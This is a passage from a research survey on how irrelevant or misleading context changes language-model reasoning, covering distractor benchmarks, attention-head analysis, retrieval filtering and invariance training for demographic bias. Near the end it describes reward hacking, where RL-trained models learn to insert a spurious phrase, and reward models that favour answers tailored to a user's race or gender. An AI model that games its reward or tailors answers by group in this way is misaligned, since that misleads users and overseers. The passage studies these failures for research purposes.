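Distractors that resembled the question more closely led to lower accuracy and longer reasoning. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, so the models seem to have used the extra reasoning on text that looked useful. In another experiment, which added misleading text to simple arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's attention to the added text was higher when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. The extra attention may have caused the errors, or harder problems may have led to both.

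Giving the models tools such as search and a calculator improved their results on clean questions but worsened them when the prompt contained distractors. Lee and colleagues suggest that an error early in a plan becomes input to later steps.

### Less checking after unrelated text

Text that doesn't resemble the question has a different effect. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models 400 olympiad-level maths problems, presenting each problem alone, beside a second problem, after a long passage of Shakespeare, and as the second question in a chat. The table shows accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the change in average reasoning length compared with the problem alone.

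| Model | Alone | Beside a second problem | After Shakespeare | Second in a chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 62.4 (−30%) | 67.8 (−43%) | 67.0 (−40%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 52.8 (−39%) | 67.0 (−32%) | 71.0 (−19%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 (−28%) | 64.0 (−51%) | 69.3 (−18%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 67.0 (−41%) | 80.3 (−14%) | 82.5 (−6%) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 65.0 (−34%) | 70.8 (−21%) | 72.8 (+3%) |

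The reasoning got shorter in every case except Kimi K2 Thinking in a chat. Accuracy fell most when the model was given a second problem, but it had to solve both, so the second problem isn't strictly irrelevant context. The Shakespeare condition is the cleaner test. Accuracy there fell by almost ten percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and by 2.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, though the smaller drop may be due to chance with 400 problems.

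Irrelevant context can shorten a model's reasoning while barely changing its accuracy, so a test that measures only accuracy can miss the effect. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 89.6% whether the questions were asked alone or after a passage of Shakespeare, but its reasoning was 16% shorter after the passage. When the same questions came second in a chat, its reasoning was 74% shorter and its accuracy fell by less than one point.

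Rodionov and colleagues read reasoning by Qwen3-32B and found that the model mentioned the Shakespeare text only briefly, to dismiss it. Adding the text shortened the reasoning, mostly after the model's first candidate answer. The part before that answer was 12% shorter and the part after it was 36% shorter, so the model seems to have checked its work less.

A shorter solution might have needed less checking, so the researchers tested the model on the same partial solutions with different amounts of unrelated text in the prompt. They cut the last 64 tokens from reasoning traces that were almost finished and had the model continue them. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no unrelated text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. With the Shakespeare, it also wrote "wait" less than half as often. It reported the highest level of confidence much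 more often when the prompt contained unrelated text.

Making the models check their work again recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The researchers took the reasoning that Gemma 4 31B had produced with the Shakespeare in its prompt and appended an instruction to check everything again. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare still in the prompt, and to 71.8% without it. Qwen3.5-27B rose from 67.8% to 68.5% with the Shakespeare and to 69.3% without it, still well below the 74.5% it scored on the problems alone.

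Asking for maximum effort in the prompt didn't prevent the reasoning from getting shorter. Fine-tuning Olmo-3-7B on examples with unrelated text largely did, but accuracy still fell. With 32,000 tokens of chat history added, the fine-tuned model scored 6.3 points lower on an easier set of maths problems than it did without the history. Before fine-tuning, the drop was 5.4 points.

These findings don't contradict those of Lee and colleagues, because a hard negative looks useful and a model can end up reasoning about it, while Shakespeare looks nothing like an olympiad problem. Neither group tested models from the second half of 2026, so it is unclear how much of either effect remains in the newest models.

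### What happens inside the network?

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of distraction inside five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. In their main example, they measured how text placed before the prompt "The capital of Germany is" changes a model's logit, or raw score, for "Berlin".

| Text before the prompt | Type of context | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
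|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | Golden (contains the answer) | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Related | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | Random | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | Irrelevant | −1.1 |
| A longer sentence about computers | Irrelevant | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Counterfactual (gives a wrong answer) | −2.6 |

If the other words' scores stayed the same, a drop of 1.1 in the score for "Berlin" would cut its odds to a third. In this example, the longer sentence about computers lowered the score almost as much as a false statement about Germany did.

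Related text can help a model by showing what kind of answer the prompt calls for. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that Llama-3.1-8B tended to continue "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but its top choices included "Spanish" when the prompt followed a sentence about the main language of Russia. They also found that irrelevant text slightly lowers the correct answer's logit.

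Kukreja and colleagues investigated why this happens when the irrelevant text doesn't suggest another answer. A transformer predicts the next word from a vector at the last position of the prompt, and attention heads add information from earlier words to that vector. The researchers found that the sentence about computers left the information stored with "Germany" essentially intact. However, some heads copied words from the irrelevant sentence to the last position, while the heads that pick out answers of the right type mostly didn't respond to it.

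They then searched for heads that attended to the irrelevant text and also contributed less to the correct answer than before. Each head h received the score

average of a_h × max(0, d_h(alone) − d_h(with text)),

where a_h is the share of its attention that goes to the added text and d_h is its direct contribution to the correct answer's logit. The high-scoring "intrusion heads" did push the model towards words such as "Computers". But "Berlin" lost support mainly because these heads drew less from the question itself, and very little of the loss came from the added text pushing against "Berlin".

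Kukreja and colleagues tested whether the heads matter by blocking the heads' attention to the added text. A head's attention always adds up to 100%, so if a head gives 40% of its attention to the added text, blocking that attention removes the text's contribution and multiplies all other contributions by 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. They chose about ten heads per model on simple factual prompts, excluding heads that retrieve answers from useful context, and then applied the same block to four other tasks. The table shows how much of the accuracy lost to distractors each intervention restored.

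| Task | Blocking about 10 heads | Blocking 20 heads, including some that read useful context | Restoring the clean vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA (questions about several documents) | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA (medical research questions) | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |

If distractors had lowered accuracy from 60% to 40%, restoring 57% of the loss would bring it back to about 51%. The last column gives the results of replacing the vector at the final position with the one from a run without the distractors. This shows where the damage is, but it isn't a practical remedy, because anyone who could do the clean run would already have its answer.

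The blocking changes accuracy on tasks the researchers did not use to choose the heads, which is good evidence that these heads carry some of the interference. The evidence that the heads form a connected pathway is weaker. Restoring what the copying heads had passed to the intrusion heads hardly changed the intrusion heads' attention, so the copying may be a parallel effect rather than an earlier stage.

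The five models were not instruction-tuned, and the one model in which Niu and colleagues found no fall in the correct answer's logit was an instruction-tuned Llama. It is therefore an open question whether intrusion heads explain distraction in chat and reasoning models. The block also requires someone to mark which part of the prompt is context, and it does not determine whether that part is relevant.

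Single words in an ordinary prompt can have similar effects. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, deleted one earlier word at a time and recorded whether the model's most likely next word changed. In one case, deleting "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, which put it behind "significant" at 12.1%. They then asked the model whether deleting a given word would change its prediction. When the deletion did change it, Qwen3.5 models wrongly answered "no" in 31% to 80% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, and Gemma 3 models in 11% to 46%.

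Many of these changes may be close calls, like the one between "complete" and "significant", and may not affect the final answer. But a model's statement that it ignored a piece of context is still weak evidence that it did. On a maths benchmark, suppressing the most influential prompt word that the model had called unimportant raised accuracy by up to 8.9 percentage points, so some of these influences do affect the answer.

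### Guarantees about questions and guarantees about models

GSM-DC's generator guarantees that its distractors are irrelevant to the questions, but showing that a model ignores them requires tests or a separate proof. If a generator has 100 distractor sentences and adds one of them at a fixed place, 100 runs are enough to determine whether a deterministic model is invariant to them on one problem. If it adds any 15 of them in a fixed order, each problem has about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ versions, which is too many to run.

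An evaluator can instead draw distractors at random and bound how often the answer changes, as with flip rates for other edits. But even a rate just under 1% could matter to someone who uses the model often. If each insertion had an independent 1% chance of changing the answer, 100 insertions would all leave it unchanged only 37% of the time. For the same reason, the 6% that Shi and colleagues reported depends on how many insertions they tried, since more insertions could have lowered that figure but not raised it.

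In ordinary language, added text can be any length, and no explicit rule defines which additions are irrelevant. A verifier that tried to cover every ten-word sentence would include "Oliver then gave all of his kiwis to his sister", which changes the correct answer. It would need a rule to exclude such sentences, and two of the best language models of early 2026 often disagreed about which sentences are irrelevant. A statistical bound for natural distractors has the same weakness, because if a relevant sentence is mislabelled as irrelevant, the bound counts a sensible response to it as a failure.

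## When does ignoring irrelevant context conflict with using relevant context?

A model that ignores everything except the question q satisfies f(q + c) = f(q) for every irrelevant context c. But it also gives the same answer when the context contains a correction, a recent fact or the document the user is asking about.

Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, therefore state two demands together. Let M be a language model before fine-tuning, M′ the same model afterwards, and a the answer that the context supports. Then

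M′(q + c) = a, if c is relevant,

M′(q + c) = M(q), if c is irrelevant.

The model gets no relevance label, so it must infer from q and c which equation applies. Li and colleagues call a context relevant only if it logically entails an answer to the question, so a passage on the right topic, or even about the right person, can still be irrelevant.

The requirement to use relevant context applies even when the context contradicts what the model learned in training. Researchers call this context faithfulness. In one example, a passage is altered to say that Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters belonged to the Rolling Stones. When asked which rock group they belonged to, a faithful model answers "The Rolling Stones", although the true answer is Pink Floyd.

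### Why one score is not enough

Suppose a test has 100 questions with a relevant passage that should change the model's answer, and 100 with an irrelevant passage that should not. A cautious model rarely changes its answer because of added text, while a receptive model often does. The table shows the percentage of questions each model handles correctly.

| Model | Relevant passage | Irrelevant passage | Average |
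|---|---|---|---|
| Discards all context | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Cautious | 60 | 95 | 77.5 |
| Receptive | 95 | 60 | 77.5 |

The cautious and receptive models have the same average, although they fail in opposite situations. The average also depends on the mix of passages. If 90% of the passages were irrelevant, the model that discards all context would score 90% and the receptive model would score 63.5%.

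Two separate scores still don't measure how often a model answers the same question correctly with both kinds of passage. If the same 100 questions appeared once with each kind, the cautious model could get both versions right for as few as 55 questions or as many as 60.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, measured this joint score for 39 models, counting modes with and without reasoning separately. Each of their 3,344 test items has one question and two contexts, only one of which contains the information needed to answer it. They told the models to answer only from the context and to reply "I don't know" if it lacked the information. Over-answering is the share of items a model answers even though the information is missing. Over-abstention is the share on which it replies "I don't know" even though the information is there. All figures are percentages.

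| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Right decision on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2 | 48.4 | 41.7 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 16.9 | 18.1 | 66.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0 | 7.5 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | 17.3 | 8.6 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no reasoning | 27.9 | 6.4 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning | 56.6 | 2.1 | 41.7 |

Of the 39 models, 34 over-answered more than they over-abstained. The reasoning mode of Qwen3.6-27B was one of them, while Olmo-3-7B, which has the same joint score, over-abstained more. Reasoning doubled over-answering in Qwen3.6-27B but nearly halved it in Qwen3.5-9B, so reasoning has no consistent effect on over-answering.

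### What is the right answer when the context doesn't help?

When the context lacks the answer, answering correctly from memory is an error in this benchmark but would be correct under the equations of Li and colleagues.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, also favour abstention. They give a model a passage saying that Bill Gates was born in Seattle and ask whether he founded Microsoft. They want the model to reply "I don't know", because the passage doesn't settle the question. This rule breaks the invariance in the previous section, since it requires the answer to change from "yes" to "I don't know" when an irrelevant sentence is added.

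*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was instructed to answer only from the context and given three true but off-topic passages with each question. It abstained in all 147 runs. With no passages, and necessarily with a different instruction, it answered 83.7% of questions correctly. Every abstention was correct under Zhou and colleagues' rule but a failure under Li and colleagues' rule.

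Whether a model should follow the context or rely on prior knowledge depends on the use. A lawyer who asks what a contract contains wants an answer from the contract, while someone who asks a search assistant for a capital city wants the right city even if the search returns false information. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) puts the choice in the prompt. If the context says that the capital of France is London, the correct answer is "London" when the instruction is to follow the context and "Paris" when it is to rely on prior knowledge.

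### Contexts that contradict learned knowledge

A knowledge conflict arises when the context and the model's training support different answers. Zhou and colleagues created conflicts by replacing the answer in a passage with another name of the same type. They kept only questions that the model could answer from memory, and measured the memorization ratio,

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s),

where p_o is how often the model gave the original answer and p_s how often it gave the substituted one. A fully faithful model has a ratio of zero.

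GPT-3.5 had a ratio of 35.2% with a plain prompt. The researchers then presented the passage as a statement by someone called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion", which a model can't know from training. Together with an instruction and worked examples containing altered facts, this reduced the ratio to 3.0%.

They also tested abstention on 113 questions about recent news. The opinion prompt and an instruction raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on unanswerable questions from 30.6% to 87.8%, and it still got every answerable question right. With worked examples added, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 14.3% to 91.8% on unanswerable questions but fell from 88.7% to 43.5% on answerable ones. Its overall accuracy rose from 55.9% to 64.9%, so that figure alone would not show the decline on answerable questions.

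Zhou and colleagues assume that the supplied text is reliable, but later researchers disagree about whether to assume this. Two studies take altered passages from ConFiQA but use opposite answer keys. Zhang, Peng and colleagues count the altered answer as correct because the instruction is to use only the context. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) counts the true answer as correct because it treats the altered passage as misinformation.

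Under the first answer key, Gemma 4 31B answered 85.5% of ConFiQA questions correctly with the original passages and 42.1% with the altered ones. It abstained only slightly more often with the altered passages, so most of the drop came from answers that were wrong under that key. Any of those answers that were true would be correct under the second key.

Some prompts in *FutureBench* (2026) instruct the model to trust its own knowledge whenever the context disagrees. This instruction protects against false passages but also makes the model reject genuine updates, such as the name of a new chief executive. *Task Matters* (2025) concludes that always following the context and always trusting memory can both be harmful. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), larger Qwen3 base models learned better from examples in the prompt but were worse at resisting misleading ones.

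### What a filter throws away

A developer could filter out irrelevant passages before they reach the model, instead of relying on the model to ignore them. The natural place for this filter is in retrieval systems, which search a collection and add the results to the prompt.

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) tested a system that uses Llama-2-13B to answer each question with and without the retrieved passage. A small classifier then checks whether the passage entails the question combined with the answer generated from that passage. If not, the system uses the answer generated without the passage. The table shows scores out of 100 when the passage is the top search result and when it was retrieved for a different question.

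| Dataset | No passage | Top result | Top result, filtered | Random passage | Random passage, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 56.0 | 39.9 | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 58.4 | 65.6 |

The filter removed the harm caused by random passages on all three datasets. It also helped on StrategyQA, where even the top search result lowered accuracy. StrategyQA contains questions that a search engine can't answer directly, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift a black rhinoceros.

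On 2WikiMQA, however, the filter removed two-thirds of the benefit of retrieval. It lowered the score by 16.1 points with top results and raised it by 5.0 with random ones. If every passage were either a top result or random, the filter would improve the average score only if more than about 76% were random.

Yoran and colleagues examined cases where the classifier rated entailment as low but the passage had led to a correct answer. In about half, the classifier had wrongly rated a passage that did entail the answer. In at least a third of the rest, the passage did not entail the correct answer or the steps towards it. The model may have combined the passage with information from its training, so even a perfect test of entailment would discard some useful passages.

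A filter that uses only the passage, without the question, can't work in general. The sentence "California's minimum wage was $10 an hour on January 1, 2016" answers a question about the minimum wage on that date but is misleading if the question is about 2015. The filter must either keep the sentence for both questions or remove it for both, so it will be wrong for one of them.

A filter that checks each passage against the question can still miss relevant ones. One question in 2WikiMQA is where Isabella of Bourbon's father died. A passage about the death of Charles I, Duke of Bourbon, may not mention Isabella, so the model can recognize it as relevant only after working out that Charles was her father. Yoran and colleagues' system therefore searches again after each intermediate question. A filter for such questions has to solve part of the problem itself, and an early mistake can make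 it discard a passage needed for the next step.

Models also have trouble judging relevance. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote 959 multiple-choice questions and paired each with two passages that supported the same wrong answer. One passage was true but about the wrong year, place or entity, and the other was false but about the right one. They tested six open models, each on questions it could answer without either passage. The true but inapplicable passage moved 29.3% of answers to the wrong option, and the false passage moved 75.4%.

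Adding a passage with the correct answer reduced these figures to 0.9% and 21.0%. A filter that keeps one extra passage may therefore do little harm if the correct passage is also present and nothing contradicts it. When a false passage appeared alongside the correct one, the models chose the wrong option in 38.1% of cases if the false passage came first and in 3.9% if the correct one did.

In a separate task, the researchers asked the models directly whether the inapplicable passage applied to the question. The models recognised the mismatch in only 62.4% of cases, and in those cases they still chose the wrong option 20.3% of the time when answering the question. Telling the models to use only applicable passages roughly halved these errors, but mainly because they abstained more. It also lowered accuracy even when the correct passage was present. The models had to choose an option without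 reasoning first, so these figures may overstate the problem for models that do reason.

### When a reader assumes that every detail matters

Logical entailment is a stricter test of relevance than people use in conversation. Suppose a user writes, "My daughter is allergic to nuts. What should I cook tonight?" The first sentence doesn't entail an answer, and the user hasn't said whether the daughter will be at dinner. Most people would still suggest something without nuts, because users normally mention things for a reason. Under the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of relation, speakers should be relevant, and listeners interpret what they hear assuming that they are.

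The assumption that text is relevant is much weaker when nobody chose to include it. A search engine returns whatever matches the query, so an allergy described on a retrieved web page is no reason to change a user's recipe. A model may therefore need to treat the same sentence differently depending on who supplied it.

This makes the results of Wang and colleagues harder to interpret, because their main prompt gives no instructions about how to use the passages. Someone asked about a wage in 2015 and given only the 2016 figure might take it as a hint that the wage was the same. Some of the 29.3% may be reasonable guesses of this kind, although the models could also have chosen "Insufficient information".

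An evaluator who marks such answers wrong is partly enforcing one reading of the question, as with the donated loaves in GSM-NoOp. In free text, a model can avoid the dilemma by suggesting a meal without nuts and explaining why. But a test that compares only final answers would count this as a failure of invariance if its author had labelled the allergy irrelevant.

### Training for both demands

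Training a model only to use relevant context, or only to ignore irrelevant context, can weaken the other ability. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents. When more of the training documents came from the question's own field, the models did better on test questions with supporting documents but worse on those with misleading documents or none. The researchers attribute this to models having less need to store information in their weights when they can find it in the prompt.

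In *Contextual Drag* (2026), training a model to start over after detecting an error in a draft solution improved its accuracy when the draft was wrong but lowered it when the draft was right.

Ordinary question-answering data can teach a model to ignore context, because the target is often the correct answer even when the passage doesn't contain it. Li and colleagues changed the target for such examples to the answer the model had given before fine-tuning. They also added altered passages, with the altered answer as the target. The largest model they trained, PaLM 540B, scored 24 times higher at following altered passages than it did after standard fine-tuning, and six times higher at resisting irrelevant ones. But their measure of resistance only checks that fewer than half of the words in the answer appear in the irrelevant passage, not whether the answer stayed the same.

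Yoran and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on a mixture of top results, low-ranked results and random passages. On 2WikiMQA, the model scored 66.9 with top results and 41.6 with random passages. Training on top results alone gave 66.7 and 37.5, so the mixture made the model more robust to random passages without reducing its accuracy with top results. A version trained and tested without passages scored 42.2, close to the mixture-trained model's score with random passages. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found in *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) that accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change.

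Reinforcement learning can directly compare answers from a model's memory with answers based on context. Knowledgeable-R1, the method in *Resisting Contextual Interference*, samples answers to a question with and without the context passage. It then treats the answers from memory as possible replies to the prompt that includes the passage, and compares their rewards with those of the answers sampled with the passage. If the memory answers earn higher rewards, training makes them more likely even when the passage is present. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, in percent, on one set of ConFiQA questions with this method and with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

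| Which source is correct | GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and passage | 93.2 | 95.2 |
| Memory only | 46.5 | 79.6 |
| Passage only | 72.2 | 69.1 |

The method gained 33 points where only memory was correct and lost three where only the passage was correct. With accurate passages, the paper reports no loss of performance relative to the untrained model, but on multi-step questions Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.8% with this method and 78.1% with GRPO. Giving more weight to passage-based answers during training closed this gap and kept most of the gain on wrong passages, so a developer can choose how to balance performance on accurate and wrong passages.

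The pairing of the training examples matters too. Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on answerable examples from multi-step questions and unanswerable ones from single-step questions. The model apparently learned to use question type as a shortcut. It answered 63.4% of the unanswerable multi-step questions and abstained on 61.7% of the answerable single-step ones.

Training on both versions of each question worked much better. On multi-step questions, it reduced Qwen3-4B's over-answering from 32.9% to 15.8% and its over-abstention from 25.8% to 16.0%. Llama-3.1-8B's over-answering fell from 56.6% to 18.1%, but its over-abstention rose from 6.5% to 10.6%. Training worked best with roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable examples.

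The improvement did not fully carry over to knowledge conflicts, which were absent from the training data. After paired training, Qwen3-4B's over-abstention on altered passages that contained an answer rose from 22.1% to 28.1%, although its over-answering fell from 27.9% to 5.4% when that answer was removed.

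## Can training make open-ended answers invariant?

A chatbot should give equally good advice on reaching a long-term savings goal whether the prompt begins "I'm a white person" or "I'm a black person". A developer can test a classifier by comparing two labels, but two chatbot replies can differ in content, tone or assumptions about the reader.

Identical wording would be the wrong target, because the right pronouns differ and sampled replies vary anyway. Demir and colleagues therefore compare behaviour. Let x and x′ be prompts that differ only in the words for race or gender, and let H(Y) be the substance, assumptions and tone of an answer Y. The model is invariant if, for every behaviour h,

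p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′).

Suppose a model advises 70% of men to invest first and the rest to pay off their debts first. It is invariant to gender if it gives women the same advice in the same proportions, even if the wording varies. If it advises only 40% of women to invest first, it is not invariant, although each answer may be sensible by itself.

Nobody can check this definition directly, because no general formula extracts recommendations and tone from free text. Demir and colleagues instead score answers with a reward model. If the scores depended only on an answer's behaviour, an invariant model's answers would have the same distribution of rewards under both prompts. Matching distributions would then be necessary for invariance but not sufficient, as with an independence signature, because different advice can get the same score.

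### Why ordinary reward training never compares the prompts

A reward model learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. The usual formula for the probability that they prefer y⁺ to y⁻ is

σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Adding one point to every reward under a prompt changes nothing, so rewards under different prompts need not share a scale.

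GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Demir and colleagues use, also works within one prompt. It samples 16 answers, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and makes the above-average answers more likely. The male and female versions of a prompt form separate groups, and no step compares the two groups.

This would matter less if the reward model's scores didn't depend on race and gender. To test whether they do, Demir and colleagues had the reward model Skywork score identical answers under both prompts, using only answers that contained no race or gender words to swap. Answers scored about 0.24 points higher on average under the white or male prompt. GRPO cancels a constant gap between prompts, but this gap varied with the answer. The male prompt raised scores by 0.38 for answers originally written to male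 prompts and by 0.09 for answers written to female prompts. On top of the constant gap, answers therefore earned an average bonus of about 0.15 under the gender prompt they were written for (0.09 for race). GRPO doesn't cancel this bonus, so it rewards the model for tailoring its answers to the group.

### Four objectives that connect the prompts

Response matching compares the model's word choices directly. After the same opening words, let q_t and q′_t be the probabilities of each possible next token under x and x′. Training minimises

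GRPO loss + λ · average JSD(q_t, q′_t),

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the divergence were zero after every possible opening, each complete answer would have the same probability under both prompts, so the model would satisfy the definition exactly. It would also have to use the same pronouns for men and women. In practice the divergence stays above zero, and small differences accumulate. If the change of prompt had a 0.5% chance of altering each token, a 500-token answer would escape unaltered only about 8% of the time.

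The other three objectives compare rewards, so they don't penalise harmless rewording. Reward symmetrization scores each answer under both prompts and averages the results:

½[r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))].

Here τ is a fixed set of rules that swaps race or gender words, turning "She can call her doctor" into "He can call his doctor". It leaves phrases such as "Black Friday" alone, and it can't change names or indirect cues. Averaging the rewards reduces the credit for an answer that scores well only under its own prompt. But it doesn't directly penalise unequal rewards, so an answer with rewards of 10 and 2 gets more credit than one with rewards of 5 and 5.

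Reward expectation matching penalises the difference between the mean rewards μ and μ′ of the answers to the two prompts, by minimising ½(μ − μ′)². In GRPO this becomes a correction to each answer's reward:

standardised reward − α(m − m′)(r_i − m),

where m is the mean reward of the other answers to the same prompt, m′ is the mean for the other prompt, and α is 0.1. If the answers to x have the higher mean, the correction reduces the credit for the best of them. A matching correction raises the credit for the best answers to x′.

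The trouble is that μ and μ′ come from different prompts, which may have different scales. Transformed reward expectation matching therefore compares the answers under one prompt at a time, using τ to rewrite the answers from the other prompt:

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])².

Suppose the reward model gives every answer one extra point under the male prompt, and a typical answer scores 6 under the female prompt and 7 under the male one. The table shows the mean reward of the answers written for men minus that of the answers written for women.

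| Answers | Each scored under its own prompt | All scored under the female prompt | All scored under the male prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for both | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Better for men by one point | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Better for women by one point | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Tailored, with a one-point bonus under their own prompt | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the first row, plain expectation matching would correct for a difference that doesn't exist. In the third, it would leave a real difference uncorrected because the reward model's constant hides it. The transformed version handles both cases correctly, because any per-prompt constant applies to both sets of answers and cancels. It also penalises the tailoring in the last row, which ordinary GRPO encourages.

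Demir and colleagues prove this cancellation and derive the corrections from the objectives. They don't prove that training brings the differences to zero.

### What training did to Qwen3-4B

Demir and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no people. The resulting model treated the groups alike but wasn't very helpful. They then trained it for 1,000 steps on pairs labelled invariant, using either ordinary GRPO or one of the four objectives.

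Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful and more biased. It produced the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval's yes-or-no decisions and the lowest accuracy on Difference Awareness questions that call for equal treatment. All four objectives slowed the growth of bias while achieving similar rewards on prompts that mentioned no people, but none restored the starting model's invariance. With plain expectation matching, for example, the DiscrimEval gap ended far above its starting value.

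Three language models rated each open-ended answer on its substance, its tone, the abilities it assumed the person had, and whether it commented on race or gender without being asked. Ordinary GRPO scored lowest on all four criteria, and transformed expectation matching had the highest overall score. The remaining failures differed between methods.

| Method | Typical remaining failure |
|---|---|
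| Response matching | Short phrases about race or gender, after which the two answers drift apart |
| Reward symmetrization | Whole paragraphs of unrequested comment on race or gender |
| Reward expectation matching | Different substance, or a focus on identity in only one answer |
| Transformed expectation matching | Mostly unrequested comments and disclaimers |

Response matching did well on the forced-choice tests but much worse on free text. One prompt asked about the role of a male or female "change management executive". The answer for the man described a general management job and added that gender was irrelevant. The answer for the woman made gender equality a central part of the job. The average divergence between next-token probabilities was only 0.007 for this pair, yet the judges gave it 27 points out of 100. In another pair, the white user read that surveys had found no racial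 gap in savings, while the Black user read that Black households had fewer assets than average.

These results don't rule out that response matching could work with a larger λ, but they show that a model can give stable answers to multiple-choice questions and still write unequal essays. BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, was even less informative because every trained model, including the one trained with ordinary GRPO, showed less bias on it than the starting model.

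The judges' scores are also limited because no judge saw both answers in a pair. Each judge read one answer and imagined the prompt with the other race or gender. A judge can catch an irrelevant remark about gender this way, but can easily miss advice that is slightly less ambitious than the advice in the unseen answer. On the starting model's answers to invariant prompts, all three judges gave the same rating 81% of the time, but most ratings were near the maximum, and agreement beyond chance was only 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Demir and colleagues also chose α = 0.1 partly because it gave the best judge score, which may slightly favour the transformed method in the comparison.

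A deployed model must also use race or gender when it matters. In a further experiment, Demir and colleagues added prompts whose answers depend on the attribute and trained on them with the ordinary reward. The two methods they tested, symmetrization and transformed matching, still scored better with the judges than GRPO did on invariant prompts, and answers to the added prompts stayed about as good as the starting model's. But the DiscrimEval gap ended at the same level as with GRPO. Transformed matching also got fewer Difference Awareness questions right when the correct answer was to distinguish between the groups.

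All this evidence comes from one small model without a reasoning mode, and from one comparison each for race and gender. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) studied longer exchanges in which five AI tutors each taught a simulated student. Reinforcement learning aimed at better teaching redistributed the bias between groups without removing it. Cues about the student's first language or immigration background produced larger gaps than cues about gender or social class, so training only on race and gender pairs could fail to address some of the larger gaps.

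### Making the reward model itself invariant

Part of the bias comes from the reward model, so a developer could try to fix that first. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply Veitch and colleagues' definition to rewards, where Z is an irrelevant property such as length. A 50-word counterfactual of a 100-word answer is hard to produce, so they use an independence signature, f(T) ⊥ Z, where T is a prompt with its answer. They sort the answers into bins by Z and add an MMD penalty for differences between the bins.

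They acknowledge that this independence is only a necessary condition, and they prove nothing about the trained reward model. Fawkes and Evans showed that a predictor can satisfy such a condition and still respond to Z in opposite ways on different inputs. The evidence for the method is therefore empirical.

In one test, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, for 93% of test prompts, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase. The penalty reduced that share to 63%, and a conditional version, which treats preferred and rejected answers separately, reduced it to 20%.

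The conditional version probably did better because the two signatures conflict here, as they do for film ratings. Even a perfect reward model would give higher rewards on average to answers with the phrase, which violates f(T) ⊥ Z but not the conditional signature. The test is also narrower than its label, sycophancy, suggests, because the user's proposed answer was correct in these prompts and the phrase was therefore a verbal habit, not agreement with a mistake.

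The same researchers measured discrimination on DiscrimEval with Llama-3 8B. The table shows the average size of the effects of gender, race and age.

| Training | Group stated explicitly | Group implied by a name |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.007 | 0.334 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.018 | 0.224 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.158 |
| Unconditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.107 |

Ordinary reward training increased discrimination when the prompt stated the group, which agrees with Demir and colleagues' result, but reduced it when only a name implied the group. When names implied the group, the conditional penalty reduced the effects of race and age but raised the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264, an increase that an average can hide.

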